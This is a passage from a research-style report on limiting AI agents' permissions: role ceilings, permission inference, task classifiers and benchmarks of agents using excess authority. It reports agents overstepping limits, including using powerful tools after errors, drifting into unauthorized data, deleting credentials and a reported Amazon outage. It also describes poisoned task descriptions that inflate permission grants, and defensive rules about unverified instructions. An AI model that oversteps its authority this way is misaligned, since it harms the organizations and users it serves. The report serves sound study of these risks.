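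The company could also use logs from agents that already do similar work. Sanders and Yue left software accounts out of their study because those accounts behaved so consistently that accurate policies were easy to derive. A few weeks of another invoice agent's logs may be enough if the invoice agent behaves as consistently as conventional software, but not if its behavior varies as much as that of the 38 employees. The company can check by mining a policy from one group of runs and testing it on another, as Sanders and Yue did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes one system, Agent-Sentry, that limits an agent's calls partly according to behavior learned from recorded runs.

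A manager who has no log could label sample requests as allowed or forbidden. *Policy by Example* (Nadkarni, Jha and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea for personal data with eight expert users. Its program predicted decisions on new cases from the most similar labelled ones and was right 76% of the time. That is too inaccurate for granting permissions automatically, but the program also helped participants find five times as many mistakes in their own labels as they found by hand.

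Copying an employee's role is quicker than any of these methods and usually worse. To match invoices, the agent needs only to read orders and draft payments, two of the five permissions in the example matrix. A copy of Ben's access would give it four. Even the clerk role without Ben's leftover right would give it three, including the right to edit supplier records. So correcting every mistake in the employees' roles would still leave the agent with too much access, because it does only part of a clerk's job.

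Role engineering is harder for general-purpose agents because it assumes that a role corresponds to a known function. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that a language model in effect represents all possible programs at once. There is also no developer to write the agent's access policy, only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security. If a company gives such an agent every permission its jobs might need, the agent holds all of them during every job. In the example, an agent that took over all of Dina's work could edit orders while it matched invoices against them, so it could make a wrong invoice appear correct. A company can avoid this by defining a role for each job and letting the agent use only one at a time.

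Roles are more useful as a ceiling on what an agent may do. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) proposes using each agent's role as its ceiling and granting narrower permissions for each task. AWS likewise recommends a permissions boundary, a maximum that still applies if someone later widens the agent's own policy. A ceiling doesn't have to match the task exactly, so the manufacturer can exclude build jobs and changes to bank details from its invoice agent's role without knowing whether the agent will ever need to open a delivery note. But the ceiling applies only to operations the agent calls directly, so the company has to check the agent's reach separately.

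## Can a language model work out which permissions a task needs?

Language models can identify many of the permissions a task needs from its description, but in tests from 2025 and 2026 they often missed some and included others that weren't needed. Identifying these permissions before the agent acts is called permission inference. If it worked reliably, a company could use a role to limit which permissions an agent can ever receive, and grant only those each task needs, even for a new agent with no usage logs.

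Like a policy mined from logs, an inferred grant can include permissions the task doesn't need (over-granting) or omit some it does need (under-granting). Suppose the invoice agent needs seven permissions and a model proposes eight, including three the agent doesn't need: sending mail, editing bank details and starting build jobs. Only five of the eight are needed, so the model has over-granted three and under-granted two. The agent could do serious damage and still couldn't finish its work, even though the total is only one too high.

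### File permissions for coding tasks

In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave models a task and a terminal environment and asked which files the agent should be able to read, write or execute. Their benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 tasks with human-reviewed permission labels, along with programs that check whether the task succeeds under the model's policy and whether an attack does. These checks are useful because a task can have more than one minimal grant, as Xu found for office software, so a policy could differ from the label and still work.

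Frontier models often left out permissions that a later step needed while granting access to unused or sensitive files. Suppose the task is to fix a bug and run the tests. A model might grant access to the source file and the test program but omit a settings file that the test program reads. It might also grant access to the user's whole home folder, including a cloud key. Telling the model to be stricter could remove access to the key but wouldn't add the settings file, and telling it to be more generous could add the settings file but would leave the key accessible.

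Giving the models more time to reason didn't solve the problem. Each model made its own kind of error more consistently. Some wrote broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others wrote narrow policies that made the task fail. A company therefore can't expect to fix a poor policy by paying for more reasoning.

Yan and colleagues blame the attempt to do two jobs at once, finding every access the task needs and rejecting every access it doesn't. Their remedy separates these jobs:

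1. The model simulates the task from start to finish and lists every access it might need.
2. It then audits each entry, asking whether the task supports it and how sensitive it is.

The simulation resembles the last step of Coyne's method for designing roles, and it should likewise show that the invoice agent needs delivery notes. The audit should then find no reason for the agent to start build jobs. But the audit covers only the listed entries, so it can't restore a permission that the simulation missed.

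The two-stage method improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too few permissions. It also made attacks less successful for every model tested. Improving both measures is encouraging because simply making a model more or less strict would usually improve one at the expense of the other.

Training may also help. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a main agent writes permissions for the subagents that do parts of its task. In one case study, about a reported boundary change, the original model gave the image analyst a whole folder and three tools for searching and reading it. The trained model gave it two images, their metadata file and one reading tool. The trained model completed all five rounds of the task, while the original completed four. This is a single example chosen for the paper, so it shows only that a much narrower grant can be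 enough.

### Calculating permissions from a plan

An ordinary program can choose the permissions instead of the model. In *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the agent's model writes a plan of the operations it will call, and a program calculates which OAuth scopes those calls require. The user then approves any scope that the agent doesn't already have.

The program arranges the scopes in a hierarchy based on inclusion. It then selects a set of scopes that together cover every call in the plan, minimizing the number of operations each scope allows, summed over the set.

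The invented vendor with four scopes shows why choosing scopes for the whole plan is better than choosing one for each call separately. If the plan reads an order and a salary, separate choices might give `orders` for the first call and `finance.readonly` for the second, with a total weight of 4. But `finance.readonly` alone covers both calls, with a weight of 2. Such overlaps are common in practice. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations have more than one scope that can authorize them.

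The cost formula counts an operation twice if two selected scopes share it. Suppose the plan edits an order and reads a salary. The agent could use `orders` and `finance.readonly` together, which allow three different operations, or `finance`, which allows four. Both options have a cost of 4, so the program could choose `finance`, even though it allows more. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another cost measure, and counting each operation once would fix this.

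Five language models received the same plans and lists of scopes as the program. Proprietary models, such as GPT-5, matched the program's answer on 70% to 83% of requests, and open models matched it on 20% to 34%. Most of the proprietary models' errors were over-grants, and they rarely under-granted except with Outlook's mail and calendar. For plans that used several apps, GPT-5's scopes allowed an average of 1.12 times as many operations as the program's, and those of the open model Qwen3-30B allowed 2.19 times as many. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

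The comparison used the program's answers as the correct ones, so it tests only the choice of scopes for a known plan. A model can misinterpret the request and write a plan for the wrong work, and the program will then calculate the smallest grant for that plan.

The requests were also synthetic. A language model wrote one for each operation in ten real apps, then wrote others that combined operations. This covers the apps thoroughly, but an office worker uses a few operations constantly and never uses most of the others, so the error rates could be quite different for ordinary work.

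Zhu and colleagues also tested real products. They compared the permissions that nine ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with the actions the connectors supported, and found that six requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector had access to 50 operations but needed 32. It could change and delete mail even though its interface advertised only reading. In this test, the program didn't have to infer the user's intentions, because the connector's list of actions was fixed. A company could run the same check on any connector before installing it.

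MiniScope's calculation and permission checks added 1% to 6% to the agent's running time, excluding the time people took to approve requests. Asking GPT-5 to choose the scopes was much slower, and tasks across several apps took 20.5 seconds instead of 5.2.

### Authorizing one exact payment

A scope can let an agent send payments, but it usually can't specify which payment. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, a system that authorizes an operation together with details such as the amount and recipient. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

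1. The user signs the request so that the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. A language model at Chase translates the request into a short program.
3. Ordinary software extracts the call that Chase should expect, which is a payment to the Citi card of one quarter of whatever balance Citi reports.
4. Citi gives the agent the balance, $1,200, with a digital signature.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches Citi's signed balance. Chase checks the signature and the arithmetic, then pays.

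If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user to approve the payment. The user doesn't have to know the balance in advance or approve each step.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. Their benchmark is also called AuthBench but is unrelated to the one for coding agents. Most of its tasks come from AgentDojo, an existing set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks. PAuth stopped all 634 calls, so the test found no over-granting. All 100 tasks ran without further approval when they spelled out every detail, but only 71 did with the original wording. The other 29 led to a question for the user, which is a mild form of under-granting.

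The 71% is probably closer to what an organization would see, because an employee who delegates a task often expects the agent to find details that the request leaves out. For example, one original task asks the agent to update next month's rent payment, and the detailed version adds that the new amount is 1,200. The researchers wrote these additions themselves, and two of the researchers checked that PAuth had extracted the right calls.

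Sharma and colleagues argue that a translation error will almost always block a legitimate call instead of allowing a harmful one, because a harmful call would get through only if the mistaken rule matched its exact amount and recipient. This is convincing if the agent and the bank make unrelated mistakes. But if they use similar models, both may misread a request in the same way, and the wrong payment would match the wrong rule. The 634 calls don't test this, because the researchers designed them to depart from a correct reading of the task.

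PAuth would also be awkward for the invoice agent. When a detail depends on a language model's reading of a document, PAuth treats it as unpredictable and asks the user. The invoice agent gets its order numbers and quantities from suppliers' documents, so the manufacturer might have to answer a question about almost every invoice.

### Predicting what people will share

Another approach is to predict what the user would allow. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool, such as passport details with a travel service. They could answer yes or no, either permanently or just once.

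The researchers then built a predictor that combines a language model with a recommendation system. The language model is given a person's earlier choices, and the recommendation system draws on people who made similar ones. The predictor was right 85.1% of the time. It granted permission in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused and withheld it in 14.8% of the cases where the person had agreed. Limiting it to high-confidence predictions raised its accuracy to 94.4% but left about three-quarters of the decisions to the user.

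About 69% of the answers in the test were yes, so always predicting yes would be right about 69% of the time. Without a person's earlier choices, the predictor caught most refusals but was right only 66.9% of the time, so it needs some history to be useful. The test also included only permanent answers, which were fewer than half of all answers, so it left out many of the cases in which people wanted the assistant to ask again.

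This study treats the data people chose to share as the correct answer, but that is often more than the task needs. When participants wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. A model that predicted these choices perfectly would copy the mistakes, just as role mining copies excess permissions. The approach also fits personal data better than company data, because an employee who is happy to share a customer's records may not have the authority to do so.

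### Combining a role with a task classifier

Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes a design for companies that grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

- The role ceiling lists the most that an agent in a given department may have.
- A task classifier reads the request and predicts which of 15 permissions it needs.
- Policy prohibitions rule out dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests.

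The agent takes no part in the prediction, so a compromised agent can't invent reasons for more access.

To test the design, Noyan used a language model to write 600 requests for an invented software company with six departments. In a separate pass, a model labelled each request with the fewest permissions it needed. Human reviewers checked 60 requests and agreed closely with the labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.917 before the reviewers resolved disagreements and 0.967 afterwards. So the labels are probably a fair reading of the invented policy.

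The first version of the data had 46 cases where a request needed a permission its department's ceiling didn't allow. Noyan cut these to three by revising the requests and the policy together. A real company could use such conflicts to find gaps in its roles. But the revision makes the ceiling look more reliable in the later test than an unrevised one would.

For the September 2026 evaluation in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, and with a simple method based on word frequencies.

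| Classifier | Tasks with over-granting | Tasks with under-granting | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% | 0.765 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 0.842 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.897 |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged across the 15 permissions. RoBERTa-large granted fewer unneeded permissions, while Haiku interrupted less work. RoBERTa-large is small enough to train in about 14 minutes, yet it came close to the much larger Haiku. This matters because a company could run RoBERTa-large without sending requests to an outside provider.

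Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real use that required precision of at least 0.90 and fewer than 10% of tasks missing a permission they needed. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. RoBERTa-large's strictest setting raised precision to 0.941 but left 27% of tasks without a permission they needed. Haiku's most generous setting reduced that share to 10%, but its precision was only 0.697.

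In the main result, the role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the risk, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. Noyan measured risk by giving each permission one to three points according to how dangerous it is, for a total of 31. Both percentages compare against an agent with all 15 permissions, which makes any restriction look good. The role ceiling is a more realistic starting point, and the classifier removed 78% of the points left under it.

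The measure also counts the removal of a permission the task needs as a reduction in risk, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. With the ceiling and classifier together, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. The small excess that remained is a better sign of progress. Permissions left in place averaged 4.85 points per task, of which the classifier's over-grants made up 0.53, or about 11%.

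The prohibitions added nothing when the classifier was working, because it never produced a forbidden combination. If an attacker gets around the classifier and the agent receives everything under its role ceiling, the prohibitions cut the risk by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments but block 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. They make no difference in the other three departments.

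The rules block so many tasks because they apply to every permission in the ceiling, not just the ones the task uses. Every department's ceiling includes the right to read uploaded files. One rule forbids combining this right with web requests, so it blocked 28 of the data department's 90 tasks, even though none of the 28 needed an uploaded file. Noyan suggests applying the rules when an agent tries to use both permissions, but hasn't tested this.

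Better classifiers may not help much until the permissions are narrower. Unnecessary database read access accounted for 34% of the remaining excess risk. That permission covers both harmless tables and sensitive customer records, so the classifier can't grant access to one without the other.

The synthetic requests include typing errors, urgent incidents and multi-step work, which makes them more realistic than tidy commands. But the training and test requests come from the same six departments, so the classifier may have learned what each department usually needs. Leaving one department out of the training data would test this. A company could get a more useful answer by collecting a few hundred of its own past requests and having the people who did the work label them.

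### Requests that leave the answer open

Employees often rely on shared knowledge when they make requests. "Do the same as last month" may be clear to a colleague but gives a classifier almost no information about which permissions the task needs. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume requests are clear. They suggest an agent could restate the task and ask the user to confirm it. This is reasonable for an unusual payment, but people would probably stop reading the confirmations if they received dozens a day.

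*MetaPermit* (2026) uses a language model to judge five things about a tool call: whether the user wants something done, whether the goal is clear, how risky the action would be, whether the goal requires this tool, and whether details such as the recipient fit the goal. Fixed rules then use these judgments to decide whether the call goes ahead. An administrator can therefore see whether the system stopped a call because the goal was unclear or because the recipient looked wrong. However, the five questions came from patterns in AgentDojo's tasks, and office requests may raise others.

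Some requests contain too little information for any model to infer the right permissions. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) includes pairs of situations in which the agent starts with the same input and only the company's records differ. For example, an employee might ask an agent to send Maria's medical certificate to an insurer, which the agent is allowed to do only if Maria has consented. A system that sees only the request has to give the same answer whether or not she has consented, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

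Looking for the missing information can also break the rules. In some of the benchmark's tasks, an unauthorized read counts as harm in itself. If Maria's consent is in the same file as her medical history, an agent may have to open the file to find out whether it had permission to do so. It would be safer for the records system to check her consent and return only a yes or no.

A model can instead judge each action as it comes up, but it also makes mistakes. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifier for this purpose missed 17% of a selected set of 52 actions that went too far.

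### Task text from outsiders

Permission inference creates a new target for attackers, because anyone who can change the task description may be able to change the grant. Noyan warns that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". The role ceiling limits the damage. However, all 600 requests in the evaluation were legitimate, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could fool the classifier. Surapani and colleagues raise the same concern about PAuth, where a manipulated request could cover more than the user intended.

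One defense is to fix the permissions before the agent reads anything from outside. In *MasDrift* (2026), a separate agent turns the user's original request into one rule for each tool. The rule sets what the tool may do and whether the agent may use it immediately, only after approval, or never. Software checks every later call against these rules. In one version, agents that pass work to each other also pass on the rules, which they can narrow but not widen.

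*SudoBench* (2026) tests a defense that depends more on the model. The system labels each document with its source and whether it has verified that source, and tells the model not to follow instructions from unverified ones. The model also has to ignore labels that appear inside the documents, since an attacker could have written them. The system's labels give the model useful information, but they don't block forbidden calls.

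Neither defense fully solves the problem when the original request contains an outsider's words. An employee may forward a supplier's email with the note "please deal with this", and then nearly all of the task description comes from the supplier. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues trust the user's own instructions but not everything in the prompt. A company could infer permissions only from what the employee wrote and ask for more detail when that isn't enough.

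The invoice agent is an easier case because its job stays the same. The manufacturer can infer permissions once, from its own description of the work, and have someone who knows the accounts department check the result. It shouldn't repeat the inference for each invoice, so that a supplier can't give the agent permission to update bank details by adding a request to an invoice. The supplier's text could still influence how the agent uses the seven permissions it has.

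## Do agents use authority they do not need?

Agents sometimes use authority they don't need while doing harmless tasks, at least in tests that give them the chance. In five studies from 2026, overall rates ranged from under 1% of runs to about 65%, depending on the model, the software around it and what the researchers counted as a violation. These results show that an excess permission can cause trouble even without an attacker. None of the studies gave people the same tasks, so it isn't clear whether agents use excess permissions more often than employees would.

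### When a weaker tool would do

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models tasks that either an ordinary tool or a more powerful one could complete. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios from areas such as databases, education and healthcare. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three that have broader access or skip safeguards. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools do this through the normal HR process, while one of the powerful tools writes directly to the employee database. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could do the job alone, so an agent never needs a powerful one.

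The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, but the second succeeds. The powerful tools always work. An agent has five turns, and Yang and colleagues count a violation if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models used authority they did not need in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, 2.6%. Tool failures made this behavior more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, but in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

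Parkinson and colleagues reran the benchmark on eight models in October 2026 and also tested three of them without tool failures. When every tool worked, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B in 6.1%. With failures, those rates were 56.6% and 63.4%. Office tools fail much less often, and if one task in 20 ran into failures like these, Qwen3-30B's rate would be about 9%. A company could probably lower it further by having its software repeat a failed call before reporting an error to the agent.

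The benchmark's main measure leaves out some unneeded use of powerful tools. An agent that tries each ordinary tool once and then picks a powerful one is not counted as committing a violation, even though a second attempt would have worked. Kimi K2.5 had a violation rate of 18.0% in the rerun but used a powerful tool in 87.3% of scenarios. After three errors in a row, an agent has some reason to try another approach, but it could also try again or report the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped and reported the problem, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools, so it completed only 19.9% of the tasks.

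### Broad skills and vague requests

Many agents choose a skill, a package of instructions for one kind of work, before they choose tools. The FORTIS benchmark from Li and colleagues tests both choices on ten models, using requests about email, online shopping and files. In the first test, a model picks one of 20 skills for each of 600 requests. In the second, it receives a skill's full instructions and picks tools from a list of about 60 for each of 1,543 requests. The models name their choices but don't carry them out, and nobody tells them to prefer less privilege.

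The ten models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests when choosing skills and on 45.2% to 66.6% when choosing tools. These failures include both excessive choices and cases where the model gave no usable answer. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate for tools, but it chose excessive tools on 43.8% of requests, the lowest rate of the ten.

Even that figure may be too high. FORTIS counts any tool outside the reference answer as excessive, whether or not it is more powerful. For example, if the reference answer only opens one message, a model that also lists the folder fails. The skill test is better here because it counts a skill as excessive only if its privilege level is higher than the request needs.

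How often models failed to choose a suitable skill depended heavily on the wording of the request. They failed 3.3% to 16.7% of the time when the request made the necessary authority fairly explicit, and 75.3% to 87.3% of the time when it suggested a broader scope than the task needed. Li and colleagues see this as a collapse of restraint, but a human assistant might also use broad access if a request sounded broad. Models also failed on 75.0% to 97.8% of requests where the broader tool was simply easier to call because it needed fewer details. This result is more worrying because a tool's convenience is not evidence of what the user wanted.

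*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when instructions are incomplete. It covers 69 routine jobs in software operations, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, with 32 versions of each instruction. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. An automatic check compares the system before and after each run. An agent commits a violation if it acts on the wrong object or does more than the job requires.

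The headline result is that agents crossed at least one of these boundaries in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. They did so in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination of model and agent software. In the other runs, the agent either did the job correctly or did nothing that the check recognized, often because it stopped to ask a question.

Vague targets caused the most errors. When the instruction named a unique object, agents that acted did exactly the right thing 67.9% of the time, compared with 8.6% when several objects fitted the description. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could affect a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it could not (65.5%). Asking would have been the sensible response to a vague target, and some models often asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38.3% of runs with the agent software OpenCode, while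 DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%.

Guessing the wrong target is a different problem from choosing an unnecessarily powerful tool. An agent told to delete "the old branch" needs permission to delete only that branch, so permission to delete any other is excess. Limiting the agent's permission to that branch would prevent it from deleting the wrong one, but permission inference can't set that limit if the request doesn't show which branch the user meant.

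### Drifting beyond the task

An agent can also begin a long task within its authority and exceed it along the way. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who asks for a follow-up email. The contact record that comes with the request contains enough to write it, but the agent also reads private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox. They distinguish four kinds of drift:

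- Data drift is reading information that the agent has no authority to read.
- Tool drift is using a tool that the agent may not use.
- Scope drift is doing more than the user asked.
- Time drift is carrying on, or arranging further work, after the task should have ended. This differs from an agent merely keeping its permissions after a task.

The benchmark has 648 tasks, most of which contain six tempting but unauthorized steps. A run counts as drifting if the agent takes at least one. The six models that completed more than 90% of the tasks drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Data drift was the most common kind and tended to come early, while agents gathered background information. Scope and time drift came later. Llama-4-Maverick drifted in only 2.9% of runs, but it completed only 27% of the tasks and so had fewer chances to overstep.

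These rates are higher because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if the agent took an unauthorized step in at least two of eight trial runs. One of the two models in those trials, Qwen3.6-35B, later had the highest drift rate of all 13 models, perhaps partly because the researchers had kept tasks on which it drifted. The boundaries also depend on professional norms that nobody states to the agent. A person who checked 20 of the tasks found that only 70% had a workable route within the boundaries.

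Much of the drift was avoidable, since at least one run succeeded without drifting on 86% of the tasks analyzed. For the three models that drifted most often, a task that led to drift once did so in about 85% of runs. Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents drift in ordinary use.

### Why the rates can't be compared

How often an agent exceeds its authority can depend more on the software around the model than on the model itself. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested four coding agents, each with three models, on 500 harmless tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and an old file with the only copy of a company's production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the credentials. Across all the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went beyond what the user had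 authorized in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code.

This model also took part in three of the other studies, so its results show how much the rate depends on the test.

| Test | What counts as a violation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ToolPrivBench | Using a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | 2.6% |
| FORTIS, choosing skills | Choosing a skill more powerful than the request needs | 40.3% |
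| FORTIS, choosing tools | Choosing any tool outside the reference answer | 56.0% |
| Qu and colleagues | Causing any forbidden effect listed for the task | 1.1% to 27.7% |
| Cao and colleagues | Making any unauthorized call listed for the task | 57.1% |

A model that almost never oversteps in one test does so more than half the time in another, partly because the tests give it different reasons to overstep. ToolPrivBench mostly measures how a model responds to errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tends to stop when it meets one. The drift benchmark offers extra information that might improve the result, and the same model often takes it. The tests also differ in how many chances a model has to overstep and at what stage they count a violation. In FORTIS, naming a tool is enough, while Qu and colleagues look for effects on files, credentials and other parts of the system.

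Even two runs of the same benchmark can give different results. Llama-3.1-8B had a violation rate of 55.9% in Yang and colleagues' test and 12.9% in the rerun, where it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. To learn how its own agent will behave, a company should therefore test that agent with the software and tools it will use.

### The disruption at Amazon

A December 2025 disruption at Amazon shows how excess permissions can contribute to workplace incidents. The coding agent Kiro reportedly deleted and recreated its working environment. AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, was reportedly unavailable for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*.

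TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* cites Financial Times sources who said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as human workers but that their output didn't go through the same approval. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* includes Amazon's reply that its AI tool Kiro asks for authorization by default.

In its own post, Amazon blames "user error", a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says no customers contacted the company about the interruption, and calls the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

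Both sides agree that someone had too much access. We can't tell from Amazon's argument whether a person doing the same job would have deleted the environment. Amazon's post doesn't include Kiro's instructions or a record of what Kiro did, so the case is much better evidence about the role's permissions than about the agent's behavior. Consistent with that reading, Amazon now requires a second person to review production access, which limits what an engineer can do with or without AI.

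### Telling an agent to use less

The easiest remedy is an instruction, such as the one Yang and colleagues wrote, which tells the model to use the minimum necessary permissions and, if a tool fails, to first retry it or use another at the same level. Parkinson and colleagues compared this instruction with labels in each tool's description that show how much privilege the tool has. For five of their models, the table gives the share of ToolPrivBench scenarios in which the model used a powerful tool at any point.

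| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

Labels alone often delayed the use of a powerful tool instead of preventing it. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. With neither labels nor the instruction, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before using the same powerful one. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked. Labels cut this model's violations from 38.4% to 19.1% by the benchmark's own measure, which therefore overstates how effective they were.

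The instruction also includes the correct response to the benchmark's errors, which is to try again. It may help less when trying again doesn't solve the problem.

An employer can also state the limits of a particular task. In 76 of Qu and colleagues' tasks, deleting the paragraph that stated these limits raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's violation rate in Claude Code from 3.9% to 15.8%. The effect was weaker when other features of the tasks also varied. For another model, GLM-4.6, it fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

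In Cao and colleagues' tests, making Qwen3.6-35B plan its work in a separate stage before executing it cut its drift rate from 61% to 8%. But among the runs that didn't drift, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

### Training an agent to prefer less

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably teach it to use less authority on harmless ones. Yang and colleagues tested this with AgentAlign, an existing safety training method. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's violations on ToolPrivBench rose.

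The researchers then trained models to prefer lower privilege. A model first learned from worked examples and then practiced in simulated scenarios. It earned 1 point for completing a task with ordinary tools and 0.3 for using a powerful tool after trying all the ordinary ones, and it lost 1 point for using a powerful tool too early. Small adjustments to the score rewarded efficiency. Qwen3-8B's violation rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics fell by less than one point.

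*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* describes a similar experiment with different tasks. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks that involved running commands and calling tools, and penalized it for using more authority than each task required. On 500 new tasks, the share of attempts that used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, while the share completed safely rose from 64% to 98%. These results come from the best of three training runs. In a smaller check, the models from the other two completed about 86% of tasks safely, compared with 98% for the best.

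The same model barely improved on ToolPrivBench until the researchers gave it 400 more training tasks, half of them modeled on that benchmark.

| Model | Training | ToolPrivBench violations before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | Refusing harmful requests | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusing harmful requests | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Preferring lower privilege, on similar scenarios | 64.9% | 27.0% |
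| Qwen3.5-4B | Preferring lower privilege, on different tasks | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 400 further tasks, half of them similar | 45.0% | 38.1% |

Training therefore seems to work best on situations like those in the training data. Yang and colleagues kept their training and test scenarios separate, but in both sets an ordinary tool fails once and then works. A model could do well by learning to retry a failed call, without learning much about privilege. This may not matter for an agent with a narrow job, because a company can train it on that job. It is a bigger problem for a general-purpose agent, which will meet situations its training did not cover.

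### Why a preference doesn't reduce reach

A learned preference changes which operations an agent is likely to call, but the agent can still call the others. Suppose the manufacturer trains its invoice agent until it exceeds its authority on only 0.79% of tasks. With 1,000 invoices a month, that happens about eight times. If the agent keeps its right to start build jobs, it can still call the 25 operations that right makes available, however rarely it does so.

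Preferences can also shift for reasons a company wouldn't expect. Parkinson and colleagues added each tool's typical response time to its description, as a comparison for the privilege labels. Response time has nothing to do with privilege, yet adding it raised DeepSeek-v3.2's violation rate from 18.6% to 30.7%. A company that relied on the model's restraint would have to retest it after even a small change to its tools.

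An agent's restraint is most valuable where the company can't remove a permission, such as the invoice agent's right to open tickets. Until it changes the payments program that acts on those tickets, the manufacturer depends partly on the agent not requesting payments that nobody wants.

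## Do access reviews remove excess permissions?

Access reviews remove some excess permissions but probably leave most of them in place. In an access review, also called access certification, a responsible person periodically confirms or revokes each permission that someone holds. In one company's campaign of more than 71,000 decisions, reviewers revoked 1.2% of the permissions. An agent that borrows an employee's access can receive any excess permissions that reviewers left in place. A company may also want to review its agents' own permissions the same way.

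### How a review campaign runs

Companies usually review access in campaigns. Gupta (2025), in *Optimizing Access Recertifications*, describes five stages:

1. The company chooses which users and permissions to review.
2. Reviewers decide whether each user should keep, change or lose access.
3. Administrators remove whatever the reviewers rejected.
4. The company documents the results for auditors.
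5. It looks for recurring problems before the next campaign.

The reviewer is usually the employee's manager, who knows the job but may not understand a permission with a technical name. For sensitive permissions, the reviewer may instead be the person in charge of the permission or the system, who understands the access but may know little about the employee. Gupta suggests quarterly reviews for administrator accounts and financial systems, and yearly reviews for low-risk access. A merger or a change of job can also trigger a review.

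Companies do many of their access reviews because of regulation. Gupta lists the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on financial reporting, the US health-privacy law HIPAA, and the PCI DSS standard for payment cards among the relevant rules. Auditors want evidence that someone accountable has reviewed who has access, and they often check that the company removed rejected permissions on time.

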